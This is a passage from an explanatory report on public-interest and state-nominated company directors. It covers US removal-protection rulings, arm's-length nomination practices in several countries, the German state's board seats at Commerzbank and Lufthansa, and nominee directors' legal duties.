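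The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 after William Pulte, the housing regulator who had made himself chair of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, accused her of mortgage fraud. The Court ruled for her because Trump had not given her the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Roberts also upheld the governors' for-cause protection. He regarded the Federal Reserve as the successor to the early national banks, which the first Congress and later ones had kept free of presidential control so that politicians could not manipulate the currency.

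Justice Thomas rejected Roberts's distinction and would have let the President remove the governors as well, while Justice Sotomayor objected that the majority had made an exception for one institution without a clear principle. The governors appoint some of the Reserve Banks' public directors and can remove any of them. By preventing the President from removing governors at will, the distinction for now protects those directors from one kind of indirect pressure.

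*Slaughter* changes little at TVA and Amtrak, where the President could already remove the appointed directors. It matters more at the Postal Service, whose governors have protection from removal. Neither ruling decides whether they keep it, but a court would probably let a President remove them. The governors could argue that delivering letters is a business and not law enforcement. However, the Postal Service also makes rules for people who use the mail and has its own police. Removal also has historical support, because early Presidents could dismiss the Postmaster General, and one of the main precedents for *Slaughter* was a 1926 case about a local postmaster.

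If so, the party limit would protect them very little. If five governors belonged to the President's party, the President could dismiss the other four and the board would still have a quorum. The remaining five, the Postmaster General and the deputy make seven members, and a quorum is six.

Cook could still lose her post if the President follows the proper procedure and the courts accept the reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court did not settle whether the President can directly remove "inferior officers," who work under another official. The service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other bodies may keep their protection if they resemble an institution from the founding era.

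### Authority or security

Suppose Calder Ferries, the invented company from earlier, were American, and the President appointed the former harbor master to its board. If the harbor master only reads board papers, asks questions and votes, he or she has the same powers as a private investor on the board, and those powers are hard to call executive. If Congress also let the harbor master order an unsafe ship to stay in port, that would be law enforcement, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss the harbor master at will.

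The more official authority Congress attaches to a new public director's seat, the less protection the director has against removal by the President. A director without such authority may be safer, but can only do what any other director can, which leaves the seat's public role unclear. In *Slaughter*, the Court left some room for seats of this kind, noting that Congress had chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University without giving them executive power, and that powers to investigate and inform may merely assist Congress.

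The second option is better than it sounds, because a lone public director relies mainly on information and persuasion, which don't require the power to give orders. The harder problem is that it's unclear what counts as executive power. The U.S. Institute of Peace does research and tries to settle conflicts abroad, but it can't regulate or punish anyone. Trump removed most of its board in March 2025. A judge ruled the removals unlawful, but in June an appeals court let them take effect for the time being because it thought the institute's work abroad was probably an exercise of executive power.

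Even a director without executive power may be removable if the statute doesn't address removal, because courts usually presume that whoever appoints an official can also remove them. Congress would have to write protection from removal into the law, and judges might not uphold it.

The Second Bank of the United States is a weaker precedent for secure public seats than their supporters might expect. The bank, whose history helped preserve Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, had government-appointed directors on a mostly private board. As Roberts mentioned in *Cook*, the President appointed five of its 25 directors and could remove them. Stockholders chose the other twenty, who were independent of him. The government directors were still useful to Andrew Jackson, who hated the bank. In 1833 they told him that it was paying for political pamphlets and that its managers kept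 them off an important committee, and he used their report to justify moving the government's deposits elsewhere. The Senate then refused to confirm four of them for another term.

### Who else could appoint

The Constitution limits the use of appointments by someone other than the President to protect directors from removal. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant federal authority must be appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department. A state governor, a private trust or a professional association can therefore fill only seats without that much authority, so their appointees would have less power in exchange for more protection from removal.

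Court-appointed directors are a partial exception. Congress may let judges appoint inferior officers, but a director with no federal official above them may not qualify as inferior, and the President might be able to remove even one who did. Court appointment is easier to defend legally as a remedy for a company's own wrongdoing. In 1974 the toy company Mattel, accused of publishing false accounts, agreed to a court order that required a majority of outside directors acceptable to the SEC and the court. Christopher Stone's proposed "special public directors" would have worked similarly. But this remedy is available only after someone proves a violation or the company settles.

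States can create public seats under their own company law, and the President cannot remove a state's appointees. For decades New Jersey's chief justice appointed several directors of Prudential, a large insurer based in the state. But a company may be able to avoid such a law by reincorporating in another state, so the approach works best where the company needs something from the state that passed the law, such as an insurance license.

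A trust can own special shares that elect some of a company's directors. Its power then comes from property and contract, and the President has no say over the trustees. Their security depends on who can replace them and who can amend the company's charter. If Congress set up the trust and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of the trustees, the reasoning in *Lebron* would probably make the trust part of the government. A bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund raises the same question about removing its commissioners.

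A non-governmental body such as FINRA could also choose directors, but letting it impose its decisions on companies would raise legal problems. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot exercise that much power without government supervision. Supervision by an agency would again give the President influence, since after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss the agency's leaders.

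Congress could instead accept the President's power to remove public directors but make removal less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules for commissions, which would also work on a government-run board. If the Postal Service needed six governors' votes for major decisions, and no more than five could belong to one party, the President's party could not act alone. Firing the other four governors would leave the board unable to make those decisions.

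The drawback is that some Presidents might be happy with a board that can't act. TVA kept its plants running while its board had no quorum, but it could not plan new ones. A supermajority rule would protect the public best where a harmful project needs the board's approval, because a paralyzed board could not stop managers from going ahead with projects that don't need it.

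## How states nominate directors at arm's length

American disputes about secure public seats have mostly been about removal. Many other governments try to protect directors earlier, by limiting politicians' influence over who gets the job, mainly in companies that the state wholly or partly owns. The state can already vote for directors there as a shareholder, so these governments have to decide which part of the state picks the candidates, and how.

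Suppose a government bought 60 percent of Calder Ferries, the invented company from earlier, and a board seat fell vacant. A full arm's-length process would start with an ownership unit, a team of officials who manage the state's shares and don't make transport policy. The unit would review the current board and publish a profile of the person Calder needs, perhaps someone who has run ship safety at a large operator. The unit, or a panel with an outside member, would then advertise the post, interview candidates and give the minister a shortlist of those it considers good enough. The minister would choose one and give reasons. Finally, the shareholders would vote, though the state's 60 percent would ensure that its candidate won.

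Ministers can still favour political allies at any of these steps. A minister who wants to appoint a party's former treasurer can ask for a profile that stresses financial skills, suggest the treasurer's name to the panel, or reject the first shortlist and wait for a better one. The main protection is that a minister would find it embarrassing to give the treasurer a job that the government had advertised for a ship safety expert.

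### The OECD guidelines

The main international standard is the OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). It recommends a process much like Calder's, in which the skills profile is based on an evaluation of the existing board and the candidates are disclosed before shareholders vote. Governments may also find it useful to keep a database of qualified people or set up a commission to oversee nominations.

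Under the guidelines, civil servants may sit on boards if they are as well qualified as the other directors and take no part in regulating the company. Ministers, heads of regulatory agencies and other politicians who can materially affect the company's business should not serve, and former politicians should wait a fixed period before joining. Ministers who want the company to do something should set it as a published objective through the ownership unit rather than pass instructions through a director. Directors should lose their seats only for good cause, not because a new government has taken office.

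The guidelines repeat the OECD's view that directors should not represent whoever appointed them. Their criteria for candidates are business experience, financial literacy and knowledge of the industry. Like the stock exchanges' tests for outside ties, these criteria don't show whether a director cares about people outside the company. The company's published objectives are supposed to protect the public's interests.

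### Norway and Sweden

Norway's government reports in *The State Ownership Report 2024* that it owns shares in 69 companies. It began to manage its shareholdings more professionally in the late 1990s, after what it calls "costly lessons" from companies that had put off necessary restructuring. *Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway* describes the resulting system as a compromise between people who trusted the state as a passive owner and people who distrusted it as an active one.

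The Norwegian state has no representatives on the boards of the companies it wholly or partly owns. According to the Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised*, civil servants may not serve if their ministry or agency regularly handles matters important to the company or its industry. Members of parliament may serve only if they are not expected to stand again, and ministers generally may not hold directorships. Where the state is the sole owner, the responsible ministry finds the candidates and elects them. Several partly owned companies instead have a nomination committee elected by the shareholders, which normally includes one ministry employee.

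A Norwegian minister has authority in a company only through the shareholders' meeting, where the minister can use the state's votes to reject a candidate or replace directors mid-term. Sometimes a minister can get a director to leave without a vote. In October 2015, Svein Aaser resigned as chair of Telenor, a telecommunications company in which the state held 54 percent, after the industry minister, Monica Mæland, said she had lost confidence in him. She objected to how he had informed her about a corruption case at a company Telenor partly owned.

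Under the Swedish Government's *State Ownership Policy 2025* (2025), employees of the unit that manages the state's companies generally sit on their boards, but active politicians may not. Units that regulate a company's industry typically don't manage the state's shares in it. The government publishes its candidates before the shareholders' meeting, and in most companies where the state owns a majority, members of parliament can attend the meeting and question the board. An official on the board can explain what the state wants and warn the state early about problems. But the official's employer answers to a minister, and unlisted state companies do not have to report which of their directors are independent of the state.

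It is hard to say how often ministers in either country overrule their officials' choices. The officials who search for candidates work for the minister, so any disagreement would normally be private, and only the final name would be made public.

### Britain and New Zealand

UK Government Investments (UKGI), a company owned by the Treasury, manages many of the British state's shareholdings. It usually puts one of its own staff on each company's board, and that person must give up the seat when they leave UKGI. In its internal guidance, UKGI (2023) recommends against giving the seat to an official who makes policy for the company, because the official would have a conflict of interest and responsibilities would be unclear. Ministers choose most of the other outside directors, and UKGI (2018) said it advised on those appointments and helped manage the process. In 2026, for example, a Treasury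 minister reappointed three directors of a state-owned investor, according to the UK Government's *Non-Executive Directors of the National Wealth Fund reappointed*.

A government code covers many British public appointments, including some to state companies. A panel with an independent member decides which candidates are "appointable," and the minister chooses among them or rejects them all and starts again. The minister can also appoint someone the panel considered unsuitable, but must consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, an independent watchdog. The minister must also justify that decision publicly and write to the relevant parliamentary committee. In exceptional cases, ministers can appoint someone without a competition.

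The Commissioner for Public Appointments' *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) recorded 449 new appointments, 51 appointments without a competition and five breaches of the code. These figures cover all kinds of public bodies, so they provide little information about company boards. They also omit cases where ministers turn down every suitable candidate and run the search again, which is the quietest way to overrule a panel. When members of parliament asked how often this happens, Shawcross (2025), the commissioner at the time, replied that the office did not collect the data.

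In the search for a chair of England's new football regulator, the panel found three candidates appointable. According to Civil Service World's *Culture secretary and department breached public appointments code, watchdog finds*, the culture department chose none of them, kept the competition open and brought back David Kogan, who had earlier withdrawn. It extended the deadline for Kogan but not for everyone else.

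The British process is also slow. Only 16.7 percent of searches in 2024–25 met the target of three months from the closing date to an offer, and at the Foreign Office the average was 273 days. Good candidates may take other jobs in the meantime. Ministers can now leave the intermediate stages to officials, but according to the UK Government's *Public institutions to get faster access to best talent under streamlined rules*, they must still agree the role description and make the final choice, which are probably the two stages where they have the most influence.

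In New Zealand the Treasury searches for directors of state companies, and the ministers who hold the shares choose among the candidates. They normally take the name to a cabinet committee first, where their colleagues can overrule them, but there is no independent commissioner. The State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986 requires only that the ministers believe a director will help the company achieve its principal objective of being a successful business. It does not require them to publish the Treasury's shortlist, so outsiders can't count how often they depart from it.

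New Zealand's ministers have sometimes appointed politicians from rival parties. A Labour-led government made Jim Bolger, a former National Party prime minister, chair of New Zealand Post. A National government then appointed Michael Cullen, who had just left parliament after nine years as Labour's finance minister, to the same board, and he succeeded Bolger as chair. It is hard to call Cullen's appointment a reward for party loyalty, but a strict waiting period for politicians would have prevented it.

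### Brazil's ban on political appointees

Brazil has relied more on bans. From 2014, prosecutors uncovered a scheme in which contractors overcharged Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, and passed some of the money to executives and to the political parties that had backed their appointments. Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais, about $2 billion, for the corrupt payments.

Congress responded in June 2016 with Law 13,303, which covers directors and senior executives of state companies. They need relevant experience, such as ten years in the company's line of work or four in a senior post. Ministers, serving legislators, party leaders and officials of the company's regulator are ineligible, as are their close relatives. Anyone who has helped run a party or an election campaign in the previous 36 months is also ineligible. At least a quarter of the board must be independent, and a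 committee in each company checks whether nominees meet the rules.

Under the law, the government still makes the choice. It holds just over half of Petrobras's voting shares, and under presidents from opposing camps it has used them to elect directors over the company's objections. In 2022 Petrobras found two of President Bolsonaro's nominees ineligible because of conflicts of interest. One was the second-ranking official in the president's chief of staff's office, and the other was the government's top tax lawyer. The government elected both that August. In April 2023 President Lula's government elected three more nominees whom Petrobras had found ineligible, including Pietro Mendes, a senior energy ministry official, who became chair. A federal judge suspended Mendes a year later, but an appeals court restored him within days.

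Politicians also tried to loosen the law. In December 2022, shortly before Lula took office, the lower house voted to cut the waiting period for party and campaign workers from 36 months to 30 days. The change would have helped Aloizio Mercadante, a leader of Lula's campaign, take over the national development bank. The bill stalled in the Senate. But in March 2023 a Supreme Court justice, Ricardo Lewandowski, suspended the waiting period and the ban on ministers and similar officials while the court considered a challenge from a party allied with Lula.

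The full court upheld the restrictions in May 2024 by eight votes to three, but it let everyone appointed during the temporary suspension keep their positions.

The law probably still kept some people out. The fights over Petrobras suggest that the rules were a real obstacle, though nobody can count the politicians whom governments never nominated because they were plainly ineligible. However, a president can look for a loyal person who meets the requirements. The law also did not protect the company's leaders from removal, and presidents pushed out four Petrobras chief executives between 2021 and 2024, mostly in disputes over fuel prices or dividends.

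### Whether professional directors do better

The best-known evidence on political connections in state companies is about chief executives. *Politically Connected CEOs, Corporate Governance, and Post-IPO Performance of China's Newly Partially Privatized Firms* (Fan, Wong and Zhang, 2007) covers 790 Chinese companies in which the state had sold some of its shares. Current or former officials ran 27 percent of them. Shares in the companies run by officials did almost 18 percent worse than shares in the others over the three years after listing. Their boards also tended to have more officials and fewer people with relevant professional backgrounds.

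Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Members at state-owned banks had much less finance and management experience, and banks whose boards knew less about finance lost more in the 2007–08 crisis. Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni (2012), in *Board Composition, Political Connections, and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises*, followed 114 Italian local utilities from 1994 to 2004. Utilities with more politically connected directors employed more people and performed worse financially.

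None of these studies assigned directors at random, and governments may put political allies into companies that were already weak or that have to do unprofitable things for the public. In the Italian study, the extra jobs at the local water company may be patronage or may be what voters wanted. The OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, which draws on practice in more than 30 economies, concludes that efforts to shield boards from political intervention have generally worked, but the OECD was judging methods it had recommended itself.

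Overall, the evidence supports choosing directors for their skills if the aim is a well-run company. It is much less useful for judging public directors, because share prices and bank losses don't measure harm to people outside the company.

### Distance and accountability

The obvious democratic objection to arm's-length nomination is that voters cannot dismiss a board as they can a government, and a minister who keeps away from a state company may let it ignore what voters want. Norway has had this argument over executive pay. NewsinEnglish.no reports that the board of Kongsberg Gruppen, a majority state-owned defense company, refused to cut bonuses from 50 to 25 percent of pay in line with government guidelines. Parties from the far left to the right-wing Progress Party wanted parliament to hold the government responsible.

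The minister still had some power. Norwegian shareholders hold a binding vote on a listed company's pay guidelines, and the state can also replace the board. The Norwegian Government is wary of instructing companies on particular matters because that blurs responsibility and could make the state liable for the results. But a minister is still answerable for leaving a board alone, because parliament can instruct the government on how to use its shares, and Norway's auditor general checks whether ministers have followed parliament's decisions, as Riksrevisjonen's *Dokument 3:2 (2025−2026)* describes.

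The objection has more force when the arm's-length convention gives ministers a respectable excuse for not asking questions. The state-owned British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon computer system had produced. In 2010 Alan Bates, a former branch manager and critic of the Post Office, asked to meet the postal minister, Ed Davey. Davey at first declined, explaining that the government had an arm's-length relationship with the company. As the only shareholder, however, the government had every legal power it needed.

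Keeping state companies at a distance from ministers is easier to defend when ministers can still intervene openly. New Zealand's State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986 lets ministers tell a state company what dividend to pay and what to include in its annual statement of objectives, but they must give the instruction in writing and present it to parliament. Voters can then see what ministers ordered, or ask after a failure why they didn't intervene.

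## State seats after a rescue: Commerzbank and Lufthansa

A government that rescues a private company becomes a part-owner quickly and usually hopes to sell its shares soon. Germany took stakes in Commerzbank, one of its largest banks, in 2009 and in the airline Lufthansa in 2020, and each time it obtained two seats on the supervisory board. The seats existed to protect public money, so the people who filled them were a shareholder's nominees, like the finance ministry official at Calder Ferries, rather than public-interest directors.

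| | Commerzbank | Lufthansa |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | €18.2 billion in 2008 and 2009 | Up to €9 billion in 2020 |
| State's stake at the start | 25 percent plus one share | 20 percent |
| State nominees on the supervisory board | Two of 20 | Two of 20 |
| State's stake in November 2026 | 13.3 percent | None |

Workers elect half of each board, so the state's nominees were two of the ten members on the shareholders' side.

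### What Commerzbank promised in return

Commerzbank agreed to buy a weak rival, Dresdner Bank, two weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. It soon needed aid from the government's new rescue fund. The fund provided about €16.4 billion as "silent participations," which absorb losses like shares but carry no votes. It spent another €1.8 billion on a quarter of the bank plus one share. In Germany, a stake of that size is enough to block mergers, charter changes and other decisions that need three-quarters of the votes at a shareholders' meeting.

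The fund also required Commerzbank to pay 9 percent interest on the silent participations, skip dividends for two years and, at first, limit each executive's pay to €500,000 a year. Commerzbank also promised €2.5 billion in loans to small and medium-sized firms. The European Commission, which must approve state aid, added conditions in May 2009. Commerzbank had to shrink its balance sheet by about 45 percent, stop buying competitors for three years and sell its property lender, Eurohypo. The Commission later let it wind Eurohypo down instead.

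All of this bound the bank without the need to win a vote on the supervisory board. The pay limit evidently worked. *16 Jahre Bundesbeteiligung an der Commerzbank und die geplante Übernahme* (2024), the federal government's answer to questions from Left party members of parliament, lists no bonuses for the bank's executives for 2008 through 2011.

The interest clause worked badly because Commerzbank owed interest only if it made a profit under German accounting rules. For 2010 it reported a profit of €1.4 billion under international rules but a loss under the German ones, so it owed nothing. A full year's interest would have been almost €1.5 billion. By autumn 2024 the fund had earned only about €1.58 billion from the rescue in 16 years, including dividends and fees for guarantees.

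A supervisory board examines the accounts, so the state's nominees could have asked about the 2010 loss. But they owed their duty to Commerzbank, which was better off not paying, so a better clause would have helped the fund more than a more aggressive director.

### Bonuses, a merger and a change of leaders

As long as the fund owns more than 10 percent of Commerzbank, the bank must do everything necessary to get two people the fund chooses elected to its board. One of them was Markus Kerber, a former finance ministry official who joined the board in 2013 while running Germany's main industry association. According to Commerzbank, he sat on the pay, risk and nominations committees. He stayed on the board after becoming a state secretary, the rank below minister, at the interior ministry in 2018.

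In 2020 the government proposed Frank Czichowski, from the state development bank KfW, and Jutta Dönges, a head of the German Finance Agency, which manages the state's shares. Harald Christ, a businessman and former treasurer of the Free Democrats, replaced Dönges in 2023, when the party's leader was finance minister. Most of these people knew finance well, but the choices were also political.

The state's nominees also had better access than the presidential appointees at Freddie Mac. Kerber sat on the pay committee, so bonuses are a fair test of how the nominees used that access. Executives' bonuses returned for 2012 and came to nearly €50 million over the next twelve years. About €33.5 million of that was for eight years in which Commerzbank paid no dividend to its shareholders, the largest of which was the state. The amounts are small for a bank of this size, and good managers may have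 expected them. Still, if the nominees objected to the bonuses, they did not stop them.

Commerzbank faced a bigger decision in 2019, when it discussed a merger with Deutsche Bank. Olaf Scholz, then the finance minister, wanted stronger German banks, and his ministry encouraged the talks. Unions feared that a merger would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The two banks ended the talks after six weeks because they expected the costs and risks to outweigh the benefits. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked the government for the dates of its meetings with executives and large shareholders during the talks. Those meetings were a more obvious channel for government influence than two seats on a board of 20.

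In 2020, the American investment firm Cerberus, which owned about 5 percent of Commerzbank, began a campaign against the bank's leaders. Finance Minister Olaf Scholz met the chief executive, Martin Zielke, and the chairman, Stefan Schmittmann, on June 24. Early in July both announced that they would leave. When opposition members asked whether ministers had suggested the departures, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) gave the dates of its meetings but declined to describe the conversations, because officials do not have to keep a record of them. It also said it was in regular contact with its nominees on the board. German law lets such nominees report some confidential matters to the government.

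The ministry stayed involved while the bank looked for a successor. Scholz's deputy, Jörg Kukies, met the leading internal candidate on August 26, and the next day both men met the new chairman, Hans-Jörg Vetter. According to a later list given to the Bundestag, Kukies met Vetter again on September 26, the day Commerzbank announced that an outsider, Manfred Knof, would get the job.

Cerberus had asked for two seats and been refused, yet Bloomberg's *Commerzbank Names Vetter as Chairman Over Cerberus Objections* (2020) credits its pressure with helping to remove both leaders, though Cerberus then failed to stop Vetter's appointment. A determined shareholder can evidently have a lot of influence without a seat, and the German finance ministry had three times as many shares as Cerberus. When Vetter's successor stepped down, he proposed Jens Weidmann, a former head of Germany's central bank,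 as his replacement "in coordination with the Federal Ministry of Finance," according to e-asfalistiki's *Change in the supervisory board chair of Commerzbank initiated* (2022).

The government's stated policy was that Commerzbank's managers develop its strategy and discuss it with the supervisory board. The government seems to have followed this policy on ordinary business. The ministry was much more involved in questions of who led the bank and who might buy it, but mostly through private conversations rather than the kind of open instructions New Zealand requires.

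### The share sale and UniCredit

On September 3, 2024, a committee of officials from several ministries decided to cut the state's stake in Commerzbank from 16.49 to 12 percent. A week later the Finance Agency offered the shares to investors overnight. UniCredit, an Italian bank that had quietly been building its own stake, made by far the highest bid and bought all of them. It paid €13.20 a share, or €702 million, according to The Star's *UniCredit acquires 4.5% stake in Commerzbank* (2024).

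Critics asked why the government had not split the block among several buyers. It replied that this would probably have lowered the price and broken European state aid rules, and that the buyers could have resold to UniCredit anyway.

The government did not consult its own nominees about the sale. It told parliament that no member of Commerzbank's supervisory board took part in the decision or knew beforehand how the sale would work. A junior finance minister telephoned Christ and Weidmann about it the next day. The government had a good reason not to consult them, since a director who knew of the sale in advance would have had a conflict of interest. But if asked, Christ or Czichowski might have warned the ministry that UniCredit was likely to bid for the whole block.

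The committee stopped further sales on September 20. Three days later Scholz, by then chancellor, publicly condemned hostile takeovers of banks. The government maintained that neither it nor Scholz had ever interfered in private business, which is hard to believe because he had just publicly discouraged a bidder.

UniCredit kept buying Commerzbank shares. In February 2025 Commerzbank announced that it would cut 3,900 jobs, mostly in Germany, to reach higher profit targets, according to a timeline on Euronext's site. The state still had its two nominees on the board, and nothing suggests that they resisted the cuts. In March 2026 UniCredit made an offer for the whole bank. The committee refused to exchange the state's shares, and the German Finance Agency's *Federal government rejects offer of UniCredit S.p.A. to exchange shares in Commerzbank* (2026) gave a low price as one reason. It also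 cited Commerzbank's lending to medium-sized firms and its importance as an employer in Frankfurt, which were public interests that the government defended as a shareholder.

The state's shares were not enough to stop the takeover. A holding above 10 percent prevents a buyer from acquiring the whole company, but not from controlling it. By July UniCredit had secured almost half of Commerzbank, which is enough to win most votes at a shareholders' meeting because many small investors don't attend.

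This also made the state's right to two seats nearly worthless. The rescue contract obliged Commerzbank to support the fund's candidates, but other shareholders were free to vote against them. By September, UniCredit reportedly wanted the state's nominees removed (n-tv, *UniCredit will offenbar Commerzbank-Aufsichtsräte der Bundesregierung loswerden*, 2026).

On November 19 the government gave up its demand for the seats and dropped its opposition to the takeover. Gulf Times' *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover* (2026) reports that UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, had promised in a letter to keep the merged German business listed and based in Frankfurt. He also promised to maintain lending to medium-sized firms, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bund trifft Einigung mit Unicredit bei Commerzbank-Übernahme*. Instead of the state's two directors, UniCredit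 will propose two independent ones who know Commerzbank and the German market. It still plans to cut about 7,000 jobs, and the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, did not say whether UniCredit had ruled out compulsory redundancies.

A week later UniCredit received its last regulatory approval and asked for a special shareholders' meeting to remove nine of the ten shareholder representatives. It wants Orcel to become chairman, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Unicredit-CEO soll Aufsichtsratschef bei Commerzbank werden*. FinanzNachrichten's *Misstrauensvotum* (2026) reported on December 3 that the meeting would be in February and would also include separate confidence votes on seven executives. Klingbeil has not said whether the state will sell its remaining shares.

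### Lufthansa

The pandemic grounded almost all of Lufthansa's planes in the spring of 2020. In May the government offered up to €5.7 billion in silent participations, a €3 billion loan and about €300 million for a fifth of the shares. It could raise its stake to 25 percent plus one share if someone attempted a takeover.

The governing parties disagreed about how much influence the state should have. Some Social Democrats wanted a real say in return for so much public money, while the Christian Democratic economy minister, Peter Altmaier, did not want the state to run an airline. Carsten Spohr, Lufthansa's chief executive, told shareholders that the company needed the state's support but not its management. Heinz Hermann Thiele, a billionaire who owned more than 15 percent of Lufthansa, also disliked the idea of the state as a large shareholder, and for a few days it looked as if he might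 block the rescue.

The compromise gave the state two seats, which it agreed not to fill with serving politicians or officials. The state's fund bought a fifth of the votes but promised not to use them on the usual business of annual shareholders' meetings, except in a takeover.

The German government chose Angela Titzrath, who ran Hamburg's port company, and Michael Kerkloh, a former head of Munich Airport, for Lufthansa's supervisory board. Both knew transport and neither was a politician, but they had run companies mostly owned by governments, and Titzrath had taken over the port company while Olaf Scholz was Hamburg's mayor. They were presumably used to dealing with politicians, which may have been part of their appeal.

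As at Commerzbank, most of the rescue's visible effects came from the contract. It banned dividends and restricted executives' pay. Interest on the silent participations was to rise from 4 percent to 9.5 percent by 2027, which gave Lufthansa a strong reason to repay early. The European Commission also required Lufthansa to give up valuable takeoff and landing slots at Frankfurt and Munich. The supervisory board found this so costly that it at first refused to approve the rescue.

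The contract did not protect jobs. Lufthansa employed about 138,000 people at the end of 2019 and about 105,000 two years later, partly because it sold its European catering business. The company had announced 22,000 surplus posts before Titzrath and Kerkloh joined the board, and there is no public sign that they tried to change the plan. France, by contrast, required Air France to drop domestic routes where a train took less than two and a half hours. It made this a condition of its aid and did not need a director on the board to impose it.

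Lufthansa repaid the silent participations by November 2021, and the fund sold its last shares in September 2022. The fund had paid €306 million for its shares and sold them for €1.07 billion, a profit of about €760 million.

### Restraint or unused influence

Lufthansa is the best example for people who think the state should stay out of a rescued company's decisions, because the company recovered, the taxpayer made money and ministers avoided long arguments over routes. But most of the profit came from the low purchase price, so it is weaker evidence for restraint than it looks. The fund paid €2.56 a share when the market price was more than three times as high, which made its 120 million shares worth over €900 million from the start. Restraint did not create that gain, though it may have helped the fund keep it by reassuring other investors.

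For years, the state's restraint at Commerzbank did not protect its investment. In September 2020 its shares, which had cost €5.05 billion, were worth €0.92 billion. Higher interest rates and the contest with UniCredit later helped them recover. In October 2024 the government calculated that it needed €32.13 for each remaining share, or about €4.57 billion, to recover its money and borrowing costs. Bloomberg Law's *Germany Rejects UniCredit’s Commerzbank Bid on Last Day* (2026) put the value of UniCredit's offer at €39 billion, which would make the state's stake of just over 12 percent worth about €4.7 billion. The state was then close to breaking even on paper, 17 years after it bought the shares. The block it sold to UniCredit for €702 million would have been worth about €1.75 billion at the same price.

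The Left party argued that the government had paid for influence and wasted it, and noted that German budget law requires the state to have appropriate influence on companies it invests in. Judging by results, that criticism is largely fair, because the state's nominees are not known to have changed any decision at either company. Supervisory boards do not publish their minutes, so the nominees may have stopped bad ideas in private, but after 17 years at Commerzbank at least one example would probably have become public.

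The nominees held two of 20 seats and owed a duty to the company, so they were in a poor position to save jobs or branches that the other shareholders' representatives wanted to cut, and they weren't necessarily wrong not to push harder. The government's best chance to protect those jobs was before it paid, when both companies needed the money badly enough to accept almost any condition. But a contract can only cover what its drafters think of, and nobody in 2009 wrote a clause for a possible Italian takeover of Commerzbank 15 years later. Many of a contract's limits also end once the company repays.

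Orcel's letter is an attempt to set such terms late, when the state has much less to offer in return. It is unclear who could enforce his promises in court. Without nominees on the supervisory board, the government will also have to check from outside the bank whether UniCredit is keeping those promises.

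## Loyalty, confidential information and reports to government

A finance ministry that puts one of its officials on a company's board usually keeps paying the official's salary and expects to hear about the company's plans. Company law requires the same official to act for the company and keep its secrets. The two demands rarely clash while the company is doing well, but they do when the ministry and the company want different things, or when the board learns something the ministry very much wants to know.

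### Whom a nominee serves

Delaware, Britain and Germany all require a nominee to serve the company. The best-known Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and had some of its own people on UOP's board. Two of them used UOP's data to calculate that the remaining shares would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24. They did not show this study to UOP's independent directors, and Signal paid $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that sitting on two boards does not dilute a director's duty to either company. It added that such directors could have stayed out of the matter. Delaware does not always require nominees to stay out, but if a nominee helps decide a deal with the appointer, a court has reason to examine the deal much more closely.

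Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may follow a contract that the company has signed, but a private promise to the appointer does not release them from this duty. In a case from the 1950s, a Scottish cooperative society had put three of its own directors on the five-member board of a textile company it controlled. The society then starved the company of cloth, and the three did nothing. The House of Lords made the society buy out the other shareholders at a fair price. Later judges have let nominees consider the appointer's wishes as long as they honestly believe the decision is good for the company. A nominee with an interest in a transaction must declare it, and many companies' internal rules then bar the nominee from voting on the transaction.

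In Germany, nobody can give a supervisory director binding instructions on how to vote, even if the director is a civil servant. According to a 2006 paper by the Bundestag's research service, the courts reason that a state that chooses to do business through a private company has to accept the rules of private companies. Under Germany's corporate governance code, supervisory directors should disclose conflicts of interest and resign if a conflict is serious and lasting.

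According to the law firm Parry Field, New Zealand makes an exception for directors of joint ventures and wholly owned subsidiaries. They may put the appointing shareholder first, even at the company's expense, if the company's constitution permits it. The exception makes sense where every shareholder has agreed to it, but it would not help a public director on the board of an ordinary listed company.

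Officials who sit on company boards can have conflicts of interest in their government work as well as in the boardroom. In the United States, a criminal statute generally bars federal employees from handling government business that affects the finances of a company on whose board they sit. An official would need a waiver to manage a rescue loan to a company while sitting on its board.

### What directors may demand and managers may withhold

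Delaware judges call a director's right to information "essentially unfettered." It covers whatever the other directors receive, including the board's legal advice, because the law treats all the directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, applied this rule to a board that had tried hard to withhold information from one of its members. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of OTK, its largest shareholder. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then prepared a deal that could have given another investor about 32 percent of the company. When Kalisman asked what was happening, he was told that nothing was. He learned of the deal the day before the vote, in emails with 462 pages of attachments.

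Laster ordered Morgans to let Kalisman see the legal advice from before the day of the vote. He also listed three situations in which a board may withhold such advice from a director:

- The director agreed to the limit beforehand.
- The board has openly set up a committee without the director, and the committee has its own lawyers.
- The director and the company have become such clear adversaries that the director can't reasonably expect to be a client of the company's lawyers.

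A mere fear that the director will leak is not enough, though concrete evidence of a plan to misuse the information might be.

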